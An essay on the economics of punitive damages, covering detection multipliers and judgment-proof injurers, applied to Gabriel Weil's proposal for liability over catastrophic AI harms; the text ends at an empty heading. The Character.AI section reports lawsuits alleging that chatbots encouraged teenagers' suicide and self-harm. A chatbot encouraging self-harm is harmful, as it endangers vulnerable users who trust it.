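# Punitive Multipliers for Undetected Harm and for Catastrophes No Court Could Hear

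## Punitive damages and the two ways an injurer can avoid paying

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay beyond the cost of the harm, to punish the wrongdoer or deter others from doing the same. They belong to tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever injured them. The standard economic argument for them is that some wrongdoers get away with it, so the ones who end up in court should pay extra. More recently, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for a different problem in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay in the magazine Noema. That problem is catastrophes so large that no court could make the injurer pay for them, and Weil's main example is advanced artificial intelligence.

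### Tort law and its remedies

A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving that injures a pedestrian or a leak that poisons a neighbor's well. The injured person (the plaintiff), rather than the state, brings the case and usually seeks money from the defendant. Nobody goes to prison for a tort, though the same act may also be a crime.

Most of the money awarded in damages is compensatory, meant to make up for the harm the plaintiff suffered. Hospital bills and lost wages are fairly easy to count, but courts also put a figure on harms that are harder to measure, such as pain or the death of a child. Punitive damages are added to compensatory damages. In the United States, where punitive damages matter most, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show more than carelessness to get them, such as malice or reckless disregard for other people's safety.

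The proper size of punitive damages has long been disputed. In *Punitive Damages*, an economic analysis for the Harvard Law Review, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) observed that American judges had struggled for many years to find coherent principles for when to award them and how much to award. In practice, the law gave weight to the reprehensibility of the conduct and the defendant's wealth. Polinsky and Shavell thought both factors fit poorly with the aim of deterrence.

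A court must decide liability before it can award damages, and there are two main rules for deciding it. Under negligence, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the injury. The inquiry is usually narrow. In Weil's example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others on the road.

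Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger pays for the resulting injuries however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that create large risks even when done carefully. The plaintiff still has to prove causation, and the harm has to be a foreseeable result of what makes the activity dangerous, so a visitor who trips over the sleeping tiger would need some other ground for a claim.

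Weil argues that courts should put the development of frontier AI, the most capable general systems, in the same legal class as using dynamite or keeping a tiger. On Weil's reading of American law, negligence was the only claim clearly available to people harmed by an AI system, and a developer that had done all the standard testing would probably not be found negligent.

### The deterrence view

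Tort law serves both to compensate victims and to deter people from causing harm. The economic argument for punitive damages starts from deterrence. On this view, an injurer who expects to pay for all the harm it risks will take the right amount of care, because that harm becomes one of its own costs.

A hypothetical chemical plant stores solvent in an old tank above the groundwater that feeds a town's wells. Each year the tank has a 10% chance of leaking, and a leak would do $1 million of harm, so the expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size) is $100,000 a year. A double-walled tank would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance of a leak to 2%, reducing the expected harm to $20,000. For the town and the plant taken together, the new tank is worth buying, because $30,000 of spending prevents $80,000 of expected harm.

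Suppose strict liability applies and the plant is certain to pay for any leak. With the old tank, it expects to pay $100,000 a year in damages. With the new one, it expects to pay $20,000 in damages plus $30,000 for the tank, or $50,000 in total. So it buys the new tank, even if no regulator orders it to and its managers don't care about the town.

By the same reasoning, if the new tank cost $90,000 a year and prevented $80,000 of harm, a plant facing only compensatory damages would keep the old one. On the deterrence view, that is the correct decision. If the court instead charged $2 million for every $1 million leak, the plant would expect to pay $200,000 a year with the old tank and $130,000 with the new one, including the cost of the tank. It would buy the new tank, at a net loss to society. A large enough overcharge could close a plant that does more good than harm. The expected payment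 should equal the expected harm, so overcharging is a mistake just as undercharging is.

Negligence gives a weaker version of the same incentive. If a court regards the double-walled tank as reasonable care, a plant that installs one owes nothing for the leaks that still happen. It has a reason to buy the tank, but none to look for a better idea or store less solvent. Under strict liability, the plant still owes the remaining $20,000 a year, so it has a reason to keep looking. This is much of why strict liability appeals to Weil, who holds that AI developers understand their own systems better than any regulator, and that today's best practices may not be enough to make those systems safe.

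The view assumes that the injurer responds to money and has at least a rough idea of the risk it is running, that courts measure harm correctly, and that someone has a right to sue. Weil concedes that some harms give nobody that right. For example, no one could bring a tort suit because AI systems had interfered in an election. Weil also doubts that liability would do much to deter governments, whose officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. These limits are separate from the argument over punitive multipliers, which concerns harm for which victims do have a legal claim but the injurer pays only in part or not at all. This can happen in two ways.

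### Harm that nobody traces to its source

In the earlier example of the plant with the old tank, the solvent seeps out slowly, and people in the town fall ill ten years later. Several factories upstream use the same chemical. The victims never learn where it came from, and many never suspect the water, so nobody sues. The plant has done $1 million of harm and pays nothing. If its managers foresaw this, they had no financial reason to replace the tank.

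The incentive fails even when victims sometimes find the source. Suppose they trace a leak, sue and win one time in four. The plant's expected damages fall to $25,000 a year with the old tank and $5,000 with the new one. The new tank still prevents $80,000 of expected harm to the town, but it saves the plant only $20,000 and costs $30,000, so the plant keeps the old tank.

Even when victims know who harmed them, the injurer may avoid paying because the claim is too small to be worth a lawyer's time or the evidence is gone. In each case, the harm has happened and the injurer has the money, but no court orders payment.

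Because of this gap, Polinsky and Shavell argued that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability for the harm. The detection multiplier turns that principle into a sum of money by dividing the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay for it, which gives $4 million for the plant that pays one time in four.

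The "only if" is the more surprising half, because it means that outrage alone does not justify a larger award on deterrence grounds. A company that does something appalling openly and is sure to be sued already expects to pay for the harm. Polinsky and Shavell mentioned one other deterrence rationale, which is that punitive damages may be needed for malicious acts to take away the wrongdoer's gain when society does not regard that gain as legitimate.

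They were doubtful about punishment as a separate goal for corporate defendants, because shareholders and customers often end up paying the damages while the employees who were to blame go unpunished. This objection is weaker against deterrence, which requires only that the people running the company anticipate the damages and act to avoid them.

### Awards that nobody can collect

In the other gap, the town knows whose tank leaked, sues, and wins the full $1 million, but the plant does not have that much. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets and insurance cannot cover the full award. If the plant's assets and insurance come to $200,000, that is its ability to pay and the most it can lose. Its expected payment with the old tank is then $20,000 a year, even though it is certain to be sued after every leak, so it again keeps the old tank.

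Past that point, greater harm costs the plant nothing more. A leak that does $1 million of damage and one that does $50 million both cost it $200,000. Weil makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people. Compensatory damages on that scale would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be even higher.

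Weil's essay describes three situations in which an adequate award is out of reach, and they differ in how much of the incentive survives:

- **Bankruptcy.** The courts work and the victims can sue, but the injurer cannot pay them in full. It still stands to lose everything it has, which is some deterrent, though a poor one when the harm is many times larger than the company.
- **Courts that no longer function.** The injurer may have survived, perhaps with money, and so may many of the victims. But the disaster has disrupted society so badly that nobody can hear the case or enforce a judgment. The injurer expects to pay nothing through the courts.
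- **No survivors.** After human extinction there is nobody to sue and nobody to pay. The expected award is again zero.

A harm in any of these situations is an unlitigable catastrophe if it is also catastrophic in scale. Bankruptcy is much more common, and most bankruptcies are unrelated to catastrophe. A recent example from the AI industry shows how bankruptcy can prevent a plaintiff from getting an award.

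Character.AI runs an app on which people chat with bots, many modeled on celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company, alleging that its platform was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families also sued, alleging that the bots had encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed to settle five of the cases, including Garcia's, earlier that year. On October 12, the company filed for Chapter 11, a form of American bankruptcy that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale.

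The families' suits were still an issue on December 3, when The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) listed private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm among the company's troubles. It is hard to tell how many remained open. A separate suit, which Kentucky's attorney general filed in January, was still pending.

How much people with unpaid claims will get now depends on what the company's assets sell for. CNN put the assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposes to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. In general, that means a buyer gets the app without the lawsuits, and people with claims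 against the old company have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. An auction in December produced a bid of over $32 million for the app and its related business, and one of $20 million from Disney, mainly for a license to some of the technology. A judge is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. It is not yet clear whether the families will be paid in full.

This was an ordinary insolvency, not a catastrophe. The alleged harms were terrible, but courts can hear claims for harms of that kind and set damages for them. Litigation was only one of the causes the company named. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its failure to bring in enough cash. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account,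 the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which come from Koebler's reporting, are consistent with that account. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month.

So the case is poor evidence that lawsuits bring down AI companies, but it does show that finding the defendant is not enough to ensure payment. The plaintiffs knew whom to sue and the courts were open, yet the value of an unpaid claim still came to depend on an auction.

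If a catastrophe left no court able to hear the case, the injurer would pay for almost none of the harm. Weil proposes collecting earlier, in smaller cases that courts can still hear, by adding punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Weil calls punitive damages a "well-established legal tool" for this purpose. But Polinsky and Shavell's economic case for them concerns an injurer who has caused harm and could pay for it, but may escape liability. Weil would apply them to a developer already in court over a modest harm, and charge it for a far larger harm that has not happened and that it could never pay for if it did. Does an argument based on the chance of escaping liability also justify punitive damages when the problem is that the injurer could not pay?

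## The multiplier for harm that escapes detection

The argument from escape comes down to a short calculation. Suppose an injurer does harm H, and there is a chance p that it will have to pay for it. If a successful case costs the injurer damages of D, its expected payment is p × D. On the deterrence view the expected payment should equal the harm, so

p × D = H, and therefore D = H/p.

This is the detection multiplier. Compensatory damages account for H of the total, which leaves a punitive part of

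H/p − H = H(1 − p)/p.

If an injurer causes $100 of harm and has a one-in-four chance of having to pay for it, total damages are $400, of which $300 is punitive. An injurer that causes this harm four times will, on average, pay $400 once, which equals the harm from all four. If the chance of paying is 1%, the punitive part is 99 times the compensatory part. An injurer that is certain to pay owes no punitive damages.

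The same calculation corrects the incentive for the chemical plant whose victims win a case after one leak in four. If the plant must pay $4 million per case, it expects to pay $100,000 a year with the old tank (10% × 25% × $4 million) and $20,000 with the new one. The new tank again saves the plant $80,000, which is more than the $30,000 it costs.

In the formula, p is the chance of being held liable as it stood when the injurer decided how careful to be. It doesn't become one just because the victims have found the injurer by the time of a trial. A firm that loses in court over the only harm it has ever caused still owes H/p, even though it has never escaped liability before, because it made its decision when it had a good chance of paying nothing.

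The multiplier is the inverse of the chance that the injurer pays, which is easy to confuse with the chance that it escapes. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo 2010) at one point describes multiplying the harm by the inverse of the chance of escape. Its worked examples use the right probability. An injurer that escapes 99% of the time pays 1% of the time, so its damages should be 100 times the harm.

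### From Bentham to Polinsky and Shavell

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a less certain punishment must be larger, growing "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty." For people who habitually commit crimes that are hard to detect, such as counterfeiting, he thought the punishment should outweigh the profit from all the similar offenses they had probably committed, not only the one that was discovered.

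Bentham based the penalty on the offender's profit, whereas the detection multiplier bases it on the victim's loss. Suppose an activity earns $1,000, does $100 of harm, and leads to a penalty one time in four. Bentham's measure requires a penalty above $4,000, which stops the activity. The detection multiplier divides the harm by the probability of a penalty (H/p), which gives $400. The injurer then expects to pay $100 and carries on, leaving society $900 better off. Bentham's measure suits offenses that lawmakers want to eliminate, while H/p suits useful activities that sometimes hurt people.

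The economist Gary Becker brought the subject into modern economics with *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his simplest model, where catching and fining offenders costs nothing, the best penalty equals the harm done by one more offense. If catching offenders costs money, the penalty should cover that cost too. Becker accepted Bentham's rule about certainty for cases where the chance of punishment is fixed. But governments can change that chance, for example by hiring more police, and Becker found that the best policy for more damaging crimes often raises both the certainty and the severity of punishment. A court setting damages has much less control over who gets sued, so its position is closer to the fixed-chance case, where Bentham's rule holds.

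*The Theory of Penalties and the Economics of Criminal Law* (Hylton, 2005) contrasts Becker's penalties, which work as prices by making offenders bear the social cost of their acts, with the view of the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner that penalties should deter offenses completely. Complete deterrence makes sense for the malicious acts that Polinsky and Shavell treated as an exception. If society places no value on the wrongdoer's gain, an award above H/p does not deter any worthwhile conduct.

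Polinsky and Shavell give the standard form of the modern rule for ordinary harms. In a footnote that Calandrillo quotes, they define P as "the probability of being found liable" and set the payment for a harm H at H/P. On this definition, an injurer escapes when no court finds it liable for a harm it did. This includes cases where victims never learn the cause of their injury and cases where they know it but don't sue.

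Calandrillo gives examples of both. A carmaker may repaint damaged cars and sell them as new, as BMW did, so that most buyers never find out. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a Motel 6 in Chicago had rented out rooms with bedbugs for months. Its guests knew they had been bitten, but few would think the bites worth a lawsuit. A jury gave each of two guests $5,000 in compensatory damages and $186,000 in punitive damages. On appeal, Posner rejected the hotel's argument that the Constitution limited the punitive damages to $20,000, partly because the award made up for the times such a wrongdoer gets away. The total of $191,000 is about 38 times the compensatory damages, which would match H/p if about one in 38 equally harmed guests had sued, though Calandrillo reports no estimate of this from the court.

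Calandrillo applies the rule more broadly than American courts do. If punitive damages exist to offset the chance of escaping liability, a hotel that did not know about its bedbugs should pay them too, because it expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm. This follows from the "if" in Polinsky and Shavell's "if, and only if," but it conflicts with the usual requirement of malice or recklessness.

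Polinsky and Shavell discuss insolvency when describing a side effect of high damages. Calandrillo cites them for the warning that a company facing large punitive awards may hand its dangerous work to a contractor with too little money to pay for an accident, and that the contractor may then take too little care. H/P doesn't correct for this. A contractor that loses in court and then goes bankrupt has not escaped liability in Polinsky and Shavell's sense, because P is the probability of being found liable, not of paying. For a defendant with enough money, the two are the same.

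### When care changes the chance of paying

The derivation treats p as fixed, but a firm's conduct can change it. For example, prosecutors may be more lenient with a company that is visibly trying to reduce its leaks, and such a company may more easily persuade a court that it met the legal standard. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, showed that this greatly changes the right multiplier.

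In Craswell's main example, a firm has a 1% chance of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of harm. It can limit the harm to $5 million by altering its operations. This reduces the expected harm from $60,000 to $50,000, so the alteration is worth making if it costs less than $10,000.

If the firm has a 25% chance of paying whether or not it acts, compensatory damages give it too little reason to act. Acting lowers its expected payment from $15,000 to $12,500, a saving of only $2,500. Multiplying damages by four raises the saving to $10,000, as the standard rule predicts.

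Now suppose the alteration also cuts the firm's chance of paying from 25% to 10%. With compensatory damages alone, its expected payment falls from $15,000 to $5,000. The $10,000 saving equals the alteration's value to society, so the firm has the right incentive to make the change, even though it still pays for only a small part of the harm it does. It gains both from smaller leaks and from a smaller chance of paying for them.

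A court could still use a multiplier here if it calculated a new one for each defendant. A firm that has not made the alteration would pay four times $6 million, or $24 million. A firm that has made it would pay ten times $5 million, or $50 million. Their expected payments are $60,000 and $50,000, so the alteration again saves $10,000. Craswell compares the larger multiplier to a tax on improvement, because it cancels the extra reward the careful firm gets from its lower chance of paying. The result is awkward to defend in court, since the more careful firm pays more than twice as much for a smaller leak.

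Legal systems rarely recompute the multiplier in this way. American antitrust law, for example, triples the damages in every case. Suppose a legislature sees that firms pay for 20% of leaks on average and multiplies all damages by five. A firm without the alteration expects to pay $75,000, and a firm with it expects to pay $25,000. The reward for a $10,000 improvement is $50,000, so firms will spend far too much on it. A fixed multiplier of four is correct for the firm without the alteration and looks too low for the firm with it, but it still produces a reward of $40,000.

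A little algebra gives the fixed multiplier that works. Let H₀ and p₀ be the harm and the chance of paying without the alteration, and H₁ and p₁ the same quantities with it. The leak is equally likely in both cases, so its probability cancels out. The firm's saving matches society's when m(p₀H₀ − p₁H₁) = H₀ − H₁, which means

m = (H₀ − H₁)/(p₀H₀ − p₁H₁).

Harms of $6 million and $5 million, with a 25% chance of paying before the alteration, give these results:

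| Chance of paying after the alteration | Recomputed multiplier for a firm that makes it | Best fixed multiplier for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.8 |

When the chance falls to 5%, even full compensation would make firms take too much care. Craswell concluded that the multiplier is "almost never necessary" for optimal deterrence, and that the best fixed multiplier is usually lower than the recomputed one and never higher.

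That conclusion applies to how much care the firm takes, not to how much of the activity it carries on. With no multiplier and a 10% chance of paying, the careful firm expects to pay $5,000 for an activity that does $50,000 of expected harm. It makes the right decision about the alteration but has too little reason to store less waste or to close. A recomputed multiplier corrects both decisions because it makes the firm's expected payment equal the full expected harm.

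Taking care can also raise the firm's chance of having to pay. Suppose the alteration includes sensors that record where a leak began, which raises that chance from 25% to 40%. With compensatory damages, the firm's expected payment rises from $15,000 to $20,000, so it would lose money by making its operations safer. A fixed multiplier can't solve this, because multiplying both figures by the same number widens the gap. Recomputing the multiplier does, because the firm then pays four times the harm without the sensors and two and a half times the harm with them.

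Under negligence, the size of the award may matter much less. If a court never mistakes reasonable care for carelessness, a firm can avoid all damages by meeting the standard, so the penalty only has to be large enough to make that worthwhile. If the double-walled tank counts as reasonable care for the plant with the leaking tank, any award above $1.2 million would persuade the plant to spend the $30,000, because the old tank would then expose it to expected damages of more than $30,000 a year. H/p would be $4 million, but an award of $40 million would have the same effect. The exact amount matters again under strict liability, or when courts make enough mistakes that a careful firm might have to pay.

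### When lawsuits are costly

The chance that an injurer pays also depends on the damages, since victims are more likely to sue when they stand to win more. *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (Hylton and Miceli, 2002), a University of Connecticut working paper, gives the example of ten victims of whom one sues. The standard rule sets damages at ten times the harm. But if the prospect of tenfold damages leads all ten victims to sue, the injurer pays ten times too much.

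In their model, every victim knows who the injurer is, but some don't sue because of the lawyers' fees, time, stress and other burdens of a suit. A victim who has lost v, and for whom these burdens amount to c, sues only if the multiplied award, m × v, is at least c. To make injurers pay for all the losses they cause under strict liability, the multiplier has to equal the victims' total losses, including the burdens of suing, divided by the losses of those who sue. A higher multiplier leads to more suits, which changes both parts of this fraction, so the multiplier and the number of suits have to be worked out together.

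Lawsuits also cost money, so full deterrence may not be worth its price. In one of Hylton and Miceli's examples, a $20 precaution cuts the chance of a $100 injury from 75% to 25%, and a lawsuit costs each side $61. If nobody can sue, the injurer takes no precaution and the expected total cost is $75. If victims can sue, the injurer takes the precaution, but the expected total cost rises to $75.50. That is $20 for the precaution plus a 25% chance of $222, which covers the injury and both sides' legal costs.

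So the lawsuits make the injurer careful but still leave society 50 cents worse off. Damages would have to be $161, the loss plus the victim's legal costs, to make the injurer bear every cost of carelessness. But the total cost would be lowest if damages were less than $61, because then nobody would sue.

Hylton and Miceli proved that, in their model, the multiplier that minimizes total cost is always lower than the one that fully deters harm. As lawsuits become more expensive, the multiplier needed for full deterrence keeps rising, while in their simulations the cost-minimizing multiplier rises at first and then falls toward zero. They thought triple damages were unlikely to minimize total cost. Choosing the lower multiplier leaves some victims uncompensated because their claims are too small to justify a trial. Someone who thinks the main purpose of tort law is to put wrongs right would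 choose the higher one.

Hylton and Miceli estimated that full deterrence would require multiplying damages by about two, both for the tort system as a whole and for car accidents. They found no strong case for multiplying damages in medical malpractice. These estimates, which they called preliminary, relied on figures that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had gathered on American accidents and litigation in the 1980s. An average across all torts is a poor guide to a case like slow groundwater pollution, where most victims may never find the source.

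### What the rule takes for granted

H/p uses the harm in court as a stand-in for harms that never get there. If the harms that escape have a different average size, E, the expected harm is pH + (1 − p)E, and the correct award is

D = H + E(1 − p)/p.

This reduces to H/p only when E equals H. Costly litigation is a reason to doubt that they are equal, because people with small losses are the least likely to sue. Suppose a faulty heater costs one person $9,000 and nine others $1,000 each, and only the first sues. One victim in ten has sued, so H/p gives $90,000. But the correct award is the total harm of $18,000, which is twice the first victim's loss. H/p can also be too low, if the injurer takes more trouble to hide its worst harms.

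The court must also measure H correctly, since the multiplier enlarges any mistake in it. Sometimes the law excludes part of the harm. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled eleven million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, maritime law barred claims for some of the losses, such as emotional distress and much of the fall in the value of fishing boats and permits. Calandrillo, who had contributed to a legal brief on the plaintiffs' side, argued that punitive damages should make up for these exclusions. The Supreme Court instead took $507.5 million as the compensatory figure and limited punitive damages to the same amount. The source of the spill was obvious, so p was close to one, and dividing by it would not have made up for the excluded losses. The court would have needed an estimate of them.

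Estimating p is harder still, because it requires a count of harms that nobody reported or traced. A given error in p changes the award more when p is small. For a harm of $100, a court that believes p is 1% will award $10,000, while a court that believes it is 2% will award $5,000. Moreover, the firm acts on its own belief about its chance of paying, which may differ from the court's estimate.

Overestimating the chance of escape also harms people other than the defendant. In Calandrillo's example, an oil company can ship its product safely enough in double-hulled tankers, at a full cost of $27 per unit including expected accidents. If the company is sure to pay for every spill but also faces punitive damages of ten times the harm, triple hulls become its cheapest option, and it has to charge $52. Customers who value the product at $50 or $40 then go without, although supplying them would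 have cost society only $27 per unit.

The multiplier works only if p is above zero. If no case can ever succeed, H/p is undefined, there is no defendant in court to charge, and the expected payment is zero however large the award would have been.

The defendant also has to be able to pay the multiplied sum, and the plant with only $200,000 in assets and insurance could not.

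## Why insolvency and destroyed courts defeat an ordinary multiplier

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how injurers behave differently when they cannot pay a full award. He published it twelve years before his article with Polinsky on punitive damages.

### How limited means change an injurer's decisions

Let x be the cost of the injurer's care and r(x) the chance of harm, which falls as x rises. The total cost to society is

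x + r(x) × H.

Under strict liability, an injurer whose victims always sue and win faces a cost of

x + r(x) × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of its ability to pay and the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the injurer's cost in this form. If the injurer can pay for the harm, the two expressions are the same. If it can't, H drops out of its cost, and it takes only as much care as would be right for a harm of size A.

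The shortfall in care can be large. Society gains from more care as long as another dollar spent on it prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, but the injurer stops spending once another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected payments. If it can pay for only a tenth of the harm, it stops when another dollar of care would still prevent about ten dollars of expected harm. An injurer with very few assets takes no care.

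An injurer that can't pay in full may still make the right decision. The chemical plant's new tank cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 10% to 2%, so each year it saves the plant an average of 8% of what a leak would cost it. At $30,000 a year, the tank pays for itself if the plant has more than $375,000 to lose, even though a leak does $1 million of harm. With only $200,000 to lose, the plant has too little at stake to buy the tank.

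The threshold is lower under negligence, because a plant that installs the new tank owes nothing for any leak. The tank therefore removes the plant's full 10% risk of liability, and $300,000 in assets is enough to make it worth buying. Shavell proved this result in general, and it counts against the strict liability that Weil favors. But his proof assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) found that strict liability can do better than negligence when care costs money.

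Paying for care also uses money that victims might otherwise have collected, which makes care slightly cheaper for an injurer facing bankruptcy. If the plant buys its tank out of the same funds that would pay for a leak, its threshold under strict liability falls from $375,000 to $367,500. Shavell notes that this effect shrinks as the harm becomes less likely, so it helps little with rare catastrophes.

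Limited assets can also keep an injurer in business when it should close. Suppose the plant earns $40,000 a year before paying for a new tank or any leaks. Even with the new tank, equipment and expected harm would total $50,000 a year, so the plant should close. But with only $200,000 to lose, it can keep the old tank, expect to pay $20,000 a year in damages, and make a $20,000 profit while causing $100,000 in expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility itself can lose only $100 million.

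Insurance could close the gap, but an injurer that can't pay in full has little reason to buy it. In an example from Shavell, an injurer with $30,000 insures itself for a liability of $100,000, and seven-tenths of its premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on its victims. In another of Shavell's examples, someone with $10,000 and a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm has an expected loss of $1,000 without insurance. Buying $1,000 of cover at a fair price costs $100 and leaves $9,900, all of which would still go to the victims after an accident, so the expected cost rises to $1,090.

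In this model, an injurer that cares only about its average outcome never buys insurance against a harm larger than its assets. A risk-averse injurer may buy it, but only if it has enough assets to protect. So insurance adds little to A unless someone requires it, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

### A harm of $1 trillion

Now take a firm that can pay $10 billion, including its insurance, and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The firm's expected payment is $10 million, because it would lose $10 billion with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The same risk of a smaller harm gives these results:

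| Size of the harm | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment | Share of the expected harm it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |

A safety measure that halved the chance of the $1 trillion harm would be worth $500 million to society but only $5 million to the firm. Halving the size of the harm would also be worth $500 million to society but nothing to the firm, which would go bankrupt either way. Liability therefore gives the firm a weak reason to prevent the disaster and no reason to reduce its size, unless the firm can bring the harm below $10 billion.

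Liability can even push the firm toward the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose an alternative design has no chance of a $1 trillion harm but a 1-in-50 chance of a $10 billion harm. Its expected harm is $200 million, a fifth of the original design's. But the firm could pay for that harm in full, so the firm's expected payment would be $200 million instead of $10 million. If the designs are otherwise equally profitable, the firm will choose the original despite its greater expected harm.

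In the $1 trillion case, a multiplier of ten raises the award to $10 trillion, but the firm still pays $10 billion. In symbols, if H is larger than A, then min(A, mH) equals A for every multiplier m of one or more.

A detection multiplier works only if the injurer has money left after paying damages for the harm, so it fails against a firm that has already lost everything. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that earlier writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, and propose treating them as separate problems.

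An injurer can have limited assets and also a chance of never having to pay. Full deterrence then requires an award of H/p, which victims can collect in full only if it is no larger than A. The multiplier can therefore fully deter only harms of at most p × A. For a firm with $10 billion that pays one time in four, the limit is $2.5 billion. The firm could cover a $5 billion harm if it were certain to pay, but the multiplier would require an award of $20 billion, twice what the firm has.

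These limits matter most for large catastrophes, and Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. If so, ordinary damages don't account for most of the expected harm.

### When no court is left

If the catastrophe destroys the courts, p is zero and H/p is undefined, so the firm does not expect to lose even its $10 billion.

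The result is almost as bad if the courts might survive. Suppose they have a 1% chance of still working after the $1 trillion disaster. The detection multiplier raises the award to $100 trillion, but the firm can pay only $10 billion. Its expected payment is 1/1,000 × 1% × $10 billion, or $100,000, against an expected harm of $1 billion.

A larger A helps with bankruptcy but not with the loss of the courts. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would hold frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what one of them could pay. This would raise the limit from one company's means to the whole industry's, which would help with a harm of $100 billion, but it would not increase liability for a disaster after which nobody could sue.

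The people who run an AI company have other reasons to avoid such a disaster, including their own survival. But in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview on a podcast about AI risk research, Weil argues that the prospect of dying along with everyone else gives developers less reason for caution than the loss of eight billion lives and all future civilization warrants. He wants the law to make up the difference.

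Any such correction has to come from another case, where a court is functioning and the developer still has money. A limits the award there too, so the proposal depends partly on how much AI developers could pay.

### How much insurance a developer could have

In the 2024 AXRP interview, Weil said that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so a $10 billion policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. Tort awards tend to be somewhat lower, so the policy would cover slightly more deaths in practice. Weil's paper used a much higher limit of $1 trillion for what insurers could cover, and Weil considered the true limit an open question.

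Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that no company holds more than $20 billion of insurance. Trout found that the largest single policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, were in the low billions, and reached the $20 billion figure by counting companies that hold several policies. The figure therefore doesn't mean that capacity had doubled since Weil's interview. Either estimate amounts to 2% or less of a $1 trillion harm, so the choice between them hardly matters at that scale.

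The insurance industry could not write a big enough policy either. Trout put the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers (the money they hold beyond what they owe) at about $1.1 trillion. One claim for $1 trillion would use up nearly all of it, and some disasters would cost far more. Oxford Law Blogs cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use an AI system to release a more destructive virus.

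AI developers may be able to buy much less insurance than an airline can, and insurers spent 2026 trying to reduce their exposure to AI. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One of them removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for injuries such as defamation (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of those requests. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), published in the trade magazine Insurance Journal,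 reported that insurers' interest in exclusions was still growing.

Insurers have reason to be wary of AI. They can price house fires because they have long records of them and most fires destroy one house. AI has little loss history, and one mistake can recur many times before anyone notices. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could approve a whole run of defective products and lead to thousands of identical claims.

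Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad AI exclusions and wanted a more nuanced approach. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government policies to help a market for AI insurance develop. The market may develop even without them. Startups have begun to offer the cover that other insurers exclude, and when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago, a large market in separate cyber insurance followed.

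Insurers' retreat probably makes less difference to catastrophes than to smaller accidents, because their policies already excluded many of the worst cases. Trout expected existing policies to exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failure, and to cap the payment for any single claim. But insurers had probably been covering most of the AI harms so far. If they stop, A falls in the cases where Weil hopes to collect for the catastrophe.

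### What the largest developers own

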